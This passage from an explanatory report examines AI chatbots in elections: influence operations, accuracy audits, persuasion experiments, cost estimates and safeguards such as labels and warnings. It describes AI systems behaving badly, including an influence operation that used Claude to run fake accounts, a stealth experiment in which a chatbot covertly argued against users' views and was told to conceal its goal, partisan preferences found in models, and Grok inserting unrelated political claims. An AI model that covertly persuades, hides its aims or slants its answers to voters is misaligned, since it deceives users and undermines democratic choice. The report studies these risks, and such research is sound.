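Campaigns that buy from Convos and its competitors could in principle be asked what they are doing, but covert operators try to stay hidden, so much of the public evidence about them comes from AI developers who caught them using their models. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, and that its models did not appear to have meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients. The operation used Claude to write comments and to determine when each account should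 like, share or reply to real people's posts. None of the content went viral, though the operators seem to have wanted a lasting presence more than a large audience.

These reports show that such operations exist, but not how common they are. Developers can't see what people do with open models on their own computers, and the reports leave out any operation that went undetected.

### Voters who ask chatbots themselves

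In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 21 per cent of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Some of those who planned to will not have done so, but the share who turn to AI on their own initiative is still many times larger than the roughly 1 per cent of voters who answer a campaign's bot.

The AI Security Institute found that 13 per cent of eligible voters in Britain, or about a third of those who used chatbots at all, had used them to find political information relevant to their choice before the 2024 general election. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian charity, describes these people as seeking advice on how to vote, which is narrower than what the institute asked about.

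Some people do ask AI for voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Rand, one of the researchers behind the December 2025 experiments, used AI before voting in a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the result. Rand warned, though, that AI tends to mirror the user's biases and to describe candidates from the user's point of view.

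He also gave the model a reliable source to work from, which many voters won't do. Matt Lusty, a Utah political consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate, citing a Donald Trump endorsement that the candidate didn't have.

### How often the election answers were wrong

Voting rules are a hard subject for language models. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that the rules vary between the 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election. A model can't infer a county's registration deadline and has to look it up.

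The largest audit of the midterms came from a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports interim results from 151,872 answers by seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. These covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships.

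In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error, so the chatbots made errors more often on practical questions about voting than on questions about candidates.

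Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The average across all seven services was 14 per cent, so if each supplied the same number of answers, the rate for the other four was only about 7 per cent.

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's election safeguards might have been switched off because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results from Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

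The design has other limits. People may type a few words into Google but ask a chatbot a full question that mentions their county or situation, which could get a better answer. Close races also attract a lot of news coverage, so a chatbot that answers well about a Senate race in a swing state may answer poorly about a school board.

Other audits produced much higher figures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models with 2,400 prompts. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29 per cent of answers to ordinary questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving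 Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates "as high as 48 percent".

| Audit | Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | 13.9% | Voting-logistics answers with an outdated or inaccurate fact |
| ISD | 29% | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or inaccurate answers |
| Forum AI | Nearly 36% | Election answers with at least one factual error |
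| Review reported by Wilkins | Up to 48% | Basic information wrong, at the highest rate found |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a bad answer. More than half of ISD's 29 per cent were incomplete or unclear answers. Only 12 per cent of all the answers it tested were inaccurate or outdated, close to the 13.9 per cent in the other audit. The 48 per cent figure is a maximum, so it shouldn't be compared with the averages. A reasonable summary is that about one in eight answers on how to vote contained a false or outdated fact, with large differences between chatbots.

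ISD's results also varied by model. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 84 per cent. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 per cent. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. Models that cost less to run tended to give less complete answers, so people who don't pay for a subscription were more likely to get poor guidance.

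Spanish speakers got worse answers in both audits. ISD found faults in 55 per cent of Spanish answers. In the other audit, 32 per cent of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

The chatbots did much better when a question contained a false or loaded premise. ISD asked, for example, how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. The models refuted the premise in 91 per cent of English answers and supported it in about 1 per cent. They probably did better here because far more people have written about the well-known myth of noncitizen voting than about a particular county's postal ballot rules and deadlines.

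These figures can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Google's AI stopped writing summaries in response to election queries in private browsing mode and began giving only links, CyberScoop reported. The change came between two rounds of the same study. OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to use information from the nonprofit Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and voting locations starting in the autumn, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics.

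Chatbots made similar mistakes outside the United States. Before the Welsh parliamentary election in May 2026, BBC journalists posed as voters and questioned five chatbots. CARE's summary describes inaccurate and confusing answers about local candidates and the voting system. In Scotland, a chatbot made up a candidate.

### How campaigns try to shape the answers

If voters ask chatbots about candidates, the candidates have a reason to influence the answers. Run for Something, a liberal group that recruits candidates, built CampSight to track how chatbots describe its candidates. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over these descriptions.

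Haines gives the example of a candidate for the board of a transit district near Denver. When people asked chatbots about the race, the chatbots often couldn't explain what the office did, or denied that it was real. The candidate created a profile on Ballotpedia, an online election reference site, and got his opponents listed too so that the site would include the race. This helped his opponents as much as him and gave voters information they would otherwise have lacked.

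Tim Chambers of the consultancy Dewey Digital advises candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia, on the discussion site Reddit and in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. He told Marketplace that candidates increasingly ask for this help. Dewey Digital also carried out the audit for Innovating for the Public Good. This is a conflict of interest, because the firm measured chatbots' answers to voters and has clients who want to change those answers, although the audit's results don't obviously help its business.

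The audit suggests that Haines's claim doesn't hold for larger races. Campaign websites made up 4.6 per cent of the sources that the chatbots cited, compared with 17 per cent for local and regional news and 10.8 per cent for national news. A candidate for a transit board can supply most of what a chatbot finds because almost nobody else has written about the race, but a Senate candidate has to compete with coverage from newspapers across the state.

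However, the balance between citations of social media and campaign websites can shift quickly. Social media was slightly ahead until October, when the services sharply reduced how often they cited it. That month they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined.

The wording of a question also changes which sources chatbots cite. When the researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites' share of citations (Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, for example) fell from 18 to 4 per cent. Local news rose to 31 per cent and partisan outlets rose to 8.3 per cent. A campaign that can't edit a chatbot's answer might therefore still influence it by getting voters to ask a hostile question, though most of the sources cited still wouldn't be partisan.

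### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

When a voter asks ChatGPT about a candidate, the answer might influence her through what it includes and how it is worded, even though the model has no instructions to persuade her.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. They took 40 popular questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations about them with five models. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it hardly any instructions in the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled each reply using a list of 40 techniques.

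Of the 7,657 replies that models wrote without instructions to persuade, all but three used at least one persuasion technique. The most common was logical appeal, which appeared in 69 per cent of all replies and 76 per cent of those about politics. Framing came second, at 34 per cent. Of the popular replies that people wrote to the same Reddit posts, 63 per cent used a technique and 23 per cent used logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony.

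The near-100 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. If giving reasons counts as persuasion, any helpful answer is persuasive, and a model that never used logical appeal would be useless. Longer replies also have room for more techniques. The users in these conversations were simulated, so the study can't show whether anyone's opinion would have changed. Its more useful finding is that models use reasons and evidence by default, the approach that worked best in the large British study.

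In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues found that 18 language models all preferred the Democratic presidential nominee to the Republican. They then had 935 registered American voters discuss the candidates with one of three models, without asking the models to persuade anyone. The Democrat's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so a 3.9-point shift in the lead requires only about 2 per cent of voters to switch. That is close to the 2.1 points Harris gained when Lin and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for her. But the 3.9-point shift is a before-and-after comparison, so the chatbots may not have caused all of it. It also comes from 2024 models, and developers may since have changed how their models discuss candidates.

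Other experiments measured what voters learn. Luettgau and colleagues, who also ran the British survey on chatbot use, randomly assigned people to research political issues by talking to a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and improved by about the same amount. Semra Sevi and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a chatbot that discusses party positions on the issues a user cares about, and tested it on nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who didn't identify with a party. Macdonald (2026) reports large effects on their knowledge.

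These results are consistent with the audits. A chatbot that gets one answer in eight wrong still gets most right, and web searches turn up errors too. Average knowledge can improve even if a few people learn the wrong deadline and miss their chance to vote. Gains in knowledge also don't rule out the kind of influence Potter and her colleagues found. If a chatbot told a voter ten true things about two candidates, six of them flattering to one candidate, she could end up better informed and a little more likely to vote for that candidate.

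## Whether these effects could change an election

Political scientists have tested how well campaigns persuade voters. To change who wins an election, a chatbot would have to be much more persuasive than ordinary campaigning or reach a great many people.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race on 34,000 people. In 59 experiments, some people watched one or two campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of its target candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved how people said they would vote by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

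A small average effect can hide large effects on particular people, so the researchers looked for those too. They found that advertisements worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and whether they attacked or praised a candidate.

A five-point scale spans four points, so an advertisement's effect of 0.05 is about 1.2 points out of 100. Each chatbot in Lin and colleagues' American experiment moved its whole audience by about 1.4 points. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one scale rates a single candidate and the other compares two. Still, their similarity suggests caution about AEI's estimate that a chatbot has about four times the effect of an advertisement, which compares a chatbot's effect on likely opponents with an advertisement's effect on everyone. In Canada, where each chatbot moved people by about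 5 points, the advantage over a typical American advertisement looks much larger.

People in the advertising experiments answered questions immediately after watching. Field experiments, in which campaigns contact real voters, have found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 of them and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Early effects can look promising, but they wear off by election day, as Mother Jones explained in its account of the research. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share, measured by precinct.

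In one exception, the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the race to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. A campaign could run the same kind of experiment with a chatbot at little extra cost if enough people talked to it.

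### Why sceptics expect little

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he says that people are generally sceptical of political messages and find reasons to discount sources they distrust. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way.

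Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had made a related argument in 2023. They argued that the supply of false stories already exceeds what most people want to read, and that the minority who seek them out can find plenty, so making more of them cheaply adds little. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view after examining 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found that half involved no attempt to deceive, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

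*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect depends more on how many people see it than on how much it persuades each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. For example, a message that reaches 10,000 people and wins over 3% of them would gain 300 supporters, while one that reaches a million and wins over 1% would gain 10,000. AI developers have made messages more persuasive, which on this view matters less than getting them seen by more people.

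The absence of any visible effect adds to the sceptics' case. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if the models persuaded people as well outside experiments as inside them, we should see signs of it. The lack of such signs is good evidence against very large effects but not against small ones, because nobody could spot a shift of a tenth of a percentage point in an election result.

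### What has changed since the early arguments

The argument about demand is weaker when voters start the conversation, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a candidate has already given it her attention. The audience is also large. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users by March 2025.

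Few of those conversations are about elections, though. Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 found that 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations rather than of people, so they don't contradict the AP-NORC poll in which a fifth of adults had turned to AI or planned to. At 0.51 per cent, two people who each have ten conversations a week would together average about one election conversation in the ten weeks before an election.

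Chatbots have also become more persuasive than the static messages and faked images that most of the early arguments were about. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a chatbot's effect on support for an immigration policy was about one and a half times that of a campaign-style video. This advantage is small compared with the differences in reach that the sceptics describe. If the chatbot reached a third fewer people than the video, the two would have about the same total effect.

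Small effects could still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Even Coppock, whose experiments found such small effects, said that advertising "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election" (quoted in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020)). But almost anything could decide an election that close, including the weather or the design of a ballot paper. The closeness of some elections is a good reason to care about small effects, but it isn't evidence that chatbots produce them.

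### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues tried to account for both persuasiveness and reach by estimating the cost per persuaded voter. They first ran a survey experiment on the same immigration policy, lower college fees for illegal immigrants. A chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the effect shrank to about 5 points about a month later.

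For the video, they assumed that a campaign would pay $50 to show an advertisement 1,000 times on YouTube, or 5 cents a viewing, and that only 1 per cent of the survey effect would remain outside the survey, because real viewers pay less attention than survey participants. One per cent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one voter in 2,000, so each persuaded voter would cost 2,000 × $0.05 = $100.

To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms and counted the people who talked to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including 5 cents for running the model. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting supporter, each supporter costs about $74. Paying people $1 to take part cut the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific cut it to $48. The $53 figure includes people who sent the chatbot only one message, and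 counting only those who sent at least two would raise it to about $73. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version of the study gives an overall range of $48 to $75.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison depends almost entirely on the discount for real-world conditions, which the researchers applied to the video but not to the chatbot. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain under those conditions. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent, and the researchers used the lowest figure, 1 per cent.

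| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, video | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% (published estimate) | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | About $340–$530 |

The video is cheaper if it keeps more than about 2 per cent of its effect. The 1 per cent figure has some support, since field experiments on general elections often find no effect. But the chatbot's effect should then shrink too, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated it. If newer models are one and a half times as persuasive as a video, and the advantage lasts, the chatbot's published range falls to $32–$49, which is still several times the cost of a video at the median expert's estimate.

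A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about college fees. Changing someone's choice of president is probably harder, so neither column shows what it would cost to win a vote for a candidate.

The number of people the chatbot could reach limited it more than its cost did. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered $1, only 73 (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot two or more messages. The response rate to the Wisconsin texts was the same. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000 voters, and that using every active American on Prolific would persuade 5,500. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

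These estimates for Meta and YouTube are nearly equal per person reached, at about 4 and 5 persuaded voters per 10,000. The video's advantage is that YouTube already sells access to tens of millions of viewers, whereas the Meta figure assumes that half the country's adults would respond like the first 8,253 people. A university also ran the Meta advertisements, and people may be less willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

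### What a million texts might do

Findings from earlier experiments and campaigns allow a rough estimate of what a texting programme achieves. Suppose a campaign texts a million registered voters a few weeks before an election.

The cautious version uses the Wisconsin response rate and counts every reply as a full conversation. It takes the effect on stated votes from the chatbot that argued for Harris, rounded to 2 points, and assumes a third of it lasts until election day. The favourable version uses the highest reply rate in the range given by the firm Vector Political, uses an effect like the one in Canada, and assumes more of the effect lasts. The turnout figures are guesses. The last column changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest cautious.

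| Assumption | Cautious | Favourable | Votes moved if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have a conversation | 0.9% | 10% | 533 |
| Added votes per 100 conversations | 2 | 5 | 120 |
| Share of the effect left on election day | One third | Two thirds | 96 |
| Turnout among these people | 80% | 90% | 54 |
| **Votes moved** | **48** | **3,000** | |

In the cautious estimate, 9,000 people talk to the chatbot, 180 change their stated vote, 60 of those changes last, and 48 of those 60 people vote. The favourable estimate moves more than 60 times as many votes, mainly because a larger share of people talk to the chatbot. Making the chatbot two and a half times as persuasive adds only 72 votes to the cautious estimate, while raising the share who talk to it to 10 per cent adds 485.

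Both versions may overestimate the effect, because they assume that people who answer a text respond like paid volunteers. If only 14 per cent of the effect carried over outside the survey, as the median expert guessed for video advertisements, the totals would fall to about 7 and 420.

On the cautious estimate, 3,000 votes could close a gap of 6,000 if they all came from the rival candidate. That would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000. But in a state where three million people vote, a gap of 6,000 is 0.2 percentage points, and few elections are that close.

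*Tailored Truths* (2025) notes that low costs could let groups with little money influence small elections, and that turnout in local council elections is only around 15 per cent. But a smaller electorate also means fewer conversations. In a town where 3,000 people vote, they would change less than one vote under the cautious assumptions and about ten under the favourable ones. The more plausible danger is that each conversation could have a larger effect than any in the table, because voters in local races know almost nothing about the candidates.

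### The nearest thing to a field trial

No campaign in the 2026 elections appears to have published a randomised trial of its chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the closest substitute, an experiment run that summer. The experiment tested an assistant that tried to change people's minds while they used it for ordinary tasks.

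The researchers built their own chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

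| Treatment | Effect (standard deviations) | Shift on a $1,500 monthly income, as a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same as the average effect of one presidential advertisement on ratings of a candidate. It barely met the study's threshold for statistical significance, and the 1-point shift in votes did not.

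There were few opportunities to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had chosen it as a topic that touches on jobs and money, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, and by the end 60 per cent of the group had seen a mention.

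But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for the people who never heard the argument, the effect doubled to 0.068, which was still less than a fifth of the overt chat's effect. People with more chances to hear about basic income received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their views didn't change any more than other participants' did. The median conversation included only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

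The comparison was also uneven because the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, whereas people in the stealth group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered a chance to make the argument in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt one. That figure is only suggestive, because what people chose to discuss determined who was in this group. Still, "ten times" compares people who had just heard the argument with a group in which some had heard it recently, some much earlier and some not at all.

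The result is good evidence that a chatbot's persuasive power falls sharply when people use it for their own purposes. The study didn't test a campaign's texting agent, which argues openly with the people who reply. It also concerned a policy that few people think much about, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Joshua Kalla helped write this study, the cost estimates and the review of field experiments. The evidence for small real-world effects therefore comes from a fairly small group of researchers, and replications by others would be valuable.

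### Rival chatbots and unequal access

Two equally persuasive chatbots could cancel each other out even if no voter talked to both. If one campaign's chatbot wins 3,000 votes in the suburbs and its rival's wins 3,000 in the countryside, the result is unchanged. But thousands of people have changed their votes, some perhaps because of false claims, so chatbots can do harm without changing who wins.

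The effects wouldn't cancel if one side had better access. AEI argues that cheap chatbots could help campaigns with less money compete, and they do remove the cost of hiring people to talk to voters. But in the Meta test without payments, each conversation cost $3.68, of which 5 cents went to running the model and the rest to advertising. Cheap models may therefore help a poor campaign get started, but a campaign with ten times the budget could still buy roughly ten times as many conversations and run more experiments to find out whom to target.

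Developers could create a different inequality by deciding what their models will argue. If a company let its model write for one candidate but not the other, the second campaign would have to find an alternative. Open models limit that power, because a campaign can run one without any company's permission.

A company that steered its own chatbot's answers to voters would be harder to counter, and it already has the audience that campaigns struggle to buy. If 20 million voters used its chatbot as often as the participants in the stealth experiment did, and the 1-point shift held for them, the company would move 200,000 people, far more than any texting programme in the table above could. This total is only an illustration, because the true shift could be zero or nearly 4 points, and it concerned a policy rather than a candidate. Still, the argument about exposure is much less reassuring about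 the companies that own the most popular chatbots than it is about campaigns.

Those companies risk losing users if their chatbots seem biased. The bias was obvious in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But even the restrained chatbot in the stealth experiment seemed slightly more biased to its users, who were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it significantly less during the experiment, but they were being paid, so it's hard to tell how many would otherwise have stopped.

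Competition between companies might not cancel out a bias that their models share, such as the preference for the Democratic nominee that *Hidden Persuaders* reported. A voter who checked one chatbot's answer against another's could have found the same preference in both.

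## What has been tried as a safeguard

One prominent proposal is to label AI-written messages so that readers know to be wary. Researchers have also tested lessons given in advance and warnings about a chatbot's motives. Developers have written rules for campaigns, and lawmakers have passed laws, though few of those laws cover typed conversations.

### Labels

Some early studies suggested that labeling text as AI-written would make it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to an AI instead of a person. These ratings don't show whether labels make arguments less likely to change people's opinions.

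*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels by measuring opinions directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.7 to 2.0, so it is unlikely to have cut persuasion by more than about 18 per cent.

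People noticed the label, since 95 per cent of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author. But its wording, "expert AI model", is more flattering than anything a law would require, and a plainer label might have had more effect.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a simpler safeguard, the EU's "AI-generated" label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when the label was displayed throughout. The label probably made little difference because at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

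A voter who gets a campaign text may not know that an AI wrote it, so she could learn more from a label than these participants did. Even then, the label might not make the message less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which conversations with a model were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

Labeling an argument as AI-generated could even make people more receptive to it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who gave people an argument against their own view and attributed it to an AI or a person. People were more open to the argument, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI. They assumed that an AI knows more, is less biased and isn't trying to persuade anyone. Tormala pointed out that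 this openness could help misinformation spread as easily as accurate information. The experiments measured receptiveness more than changes of opinion, so they don't contradict the finding that labels have little effect on persuasion.

The Debrief reported on another study, in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. If that result holds up, labeling AI text could do harm.

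### Warnings about motives

If people assume that an AI isn't trying to persuade them, correcting that assumption should protect them more than telling them it is an AI. A third group in the British experiment saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without any disclosure.

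These participants argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They didn't cut the conversation short, but the experiment required at least two rounds, whereas a voter at home could stop replying at any time. The instruction to conceal the chatbot's purpose may also have caused much of the distrust. A campaign that told its chatbot to be open about its purpose might lose less trust by publishing its instructions.

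In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a general warning also works. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some people read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Others also learned which side their chatbot would take, but this extra information made no significant difference. Overall, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent without significantly reducing people's general trust in AI.

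The 48 per cent reduction depends on the method of averaging. The researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and type of argument, then combined the percentages. The warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which implies a reduction of only a quarter. The 8.4 is very imprecise, with a range from 0.5 to 16.3, and may include movement the chatbot didn't cause. The warnings clearly helped, but it is less certain that they halved the shift.

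Accusing a chatbot of political bias also makes it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct one misconception per person over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen, and a quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Half of these also read about the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

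On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the warning about training data and 0.86 after the version with Altman. After the blank screen, 34 per cent of people abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 22 per cent after the strongest warning. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot.

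| What people learned beforehand | Reduction in persuasion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI | None detected | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| AI systems can be biased | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 23% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| Models can be prompted to persuade | 46% | Orchinik and Rand |
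| This chatbot's goal and instructions | About 50% | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The studies differ in topics and models, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the notices that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot might be working against them, while those that described AI in general terms had no effect. Even a specific warning can fail. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered a chatbot's success rate in a shopping experiment from about 61 to 55.5 per cent, which was not a significant drop.

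Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists, so the people who resisted it kept more of their misconceptions. The warning reduced persuasion about equally in both parties, although Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. A politician who dislikes what chatbots tell voters could use the same tactic. None of these experiments compared a truthful chatbot with one that gave false information, so they can't show whether warnings make people more discerning or only harder to persuade.

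### Teaching people in advance

Another approach is prebunking, which means refuting a falsehood before people come across it. A team led from Caltech tested this on 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). The team had GPT-4o write refutations of rumours about voter fraud and inaccurate voter rolls. Some participants received a refutation, either as an article or from a chatbot, while others received material on a neutral subject. Everyone then read two real articles promoting the rumours.

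On a scale from 0 to 10, people who received the neutral material moved 0.19 points towards believing the rumours, while those who received a refutation moved 0.13 points away. The difference was 0.32 points, and it was still 0.20 after the election. The effect of prebunking was small compared with the gap between the parties. Before the experiment, Republicans averaged about 7.0 and Democrats about 2.5, so the 0.32-point difference was about 7 per cent of that gap.

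Belief in rumours that a participant's refutation had not covered fell by 0.48 points, more than belief in those it had covered. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance to election rumours. The drop may have been larger because participants hadn't just read articles promoting those rumours. Confidence in the national election also rose slightly, but the gain was no longer detectable once people knew who had won.

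Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. Only 624 people were assigned to articles, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but an election office could reasonably start with articles because they are cheaper. Knowing which rumours to refute is harder. The study used rumours that were already circulating, and the people who had been taught about them were tested against a fixed article. A persuasive chatbot could invent a new claim during the conversation or answer the refutation.

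### What developers forbid

Developers can act before a message reaches anyone by restricting how campaigns use their models. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaign messages at scale, including automated texts and messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person reviews them first. It also bans public-facing campaign chatbots. A texting agent like the one in Wisconsin would break the rules if it ran on an OpenAI model. Campaigns may still use OpenAI's models to summarise research or help draft a speech that a person will deliver.

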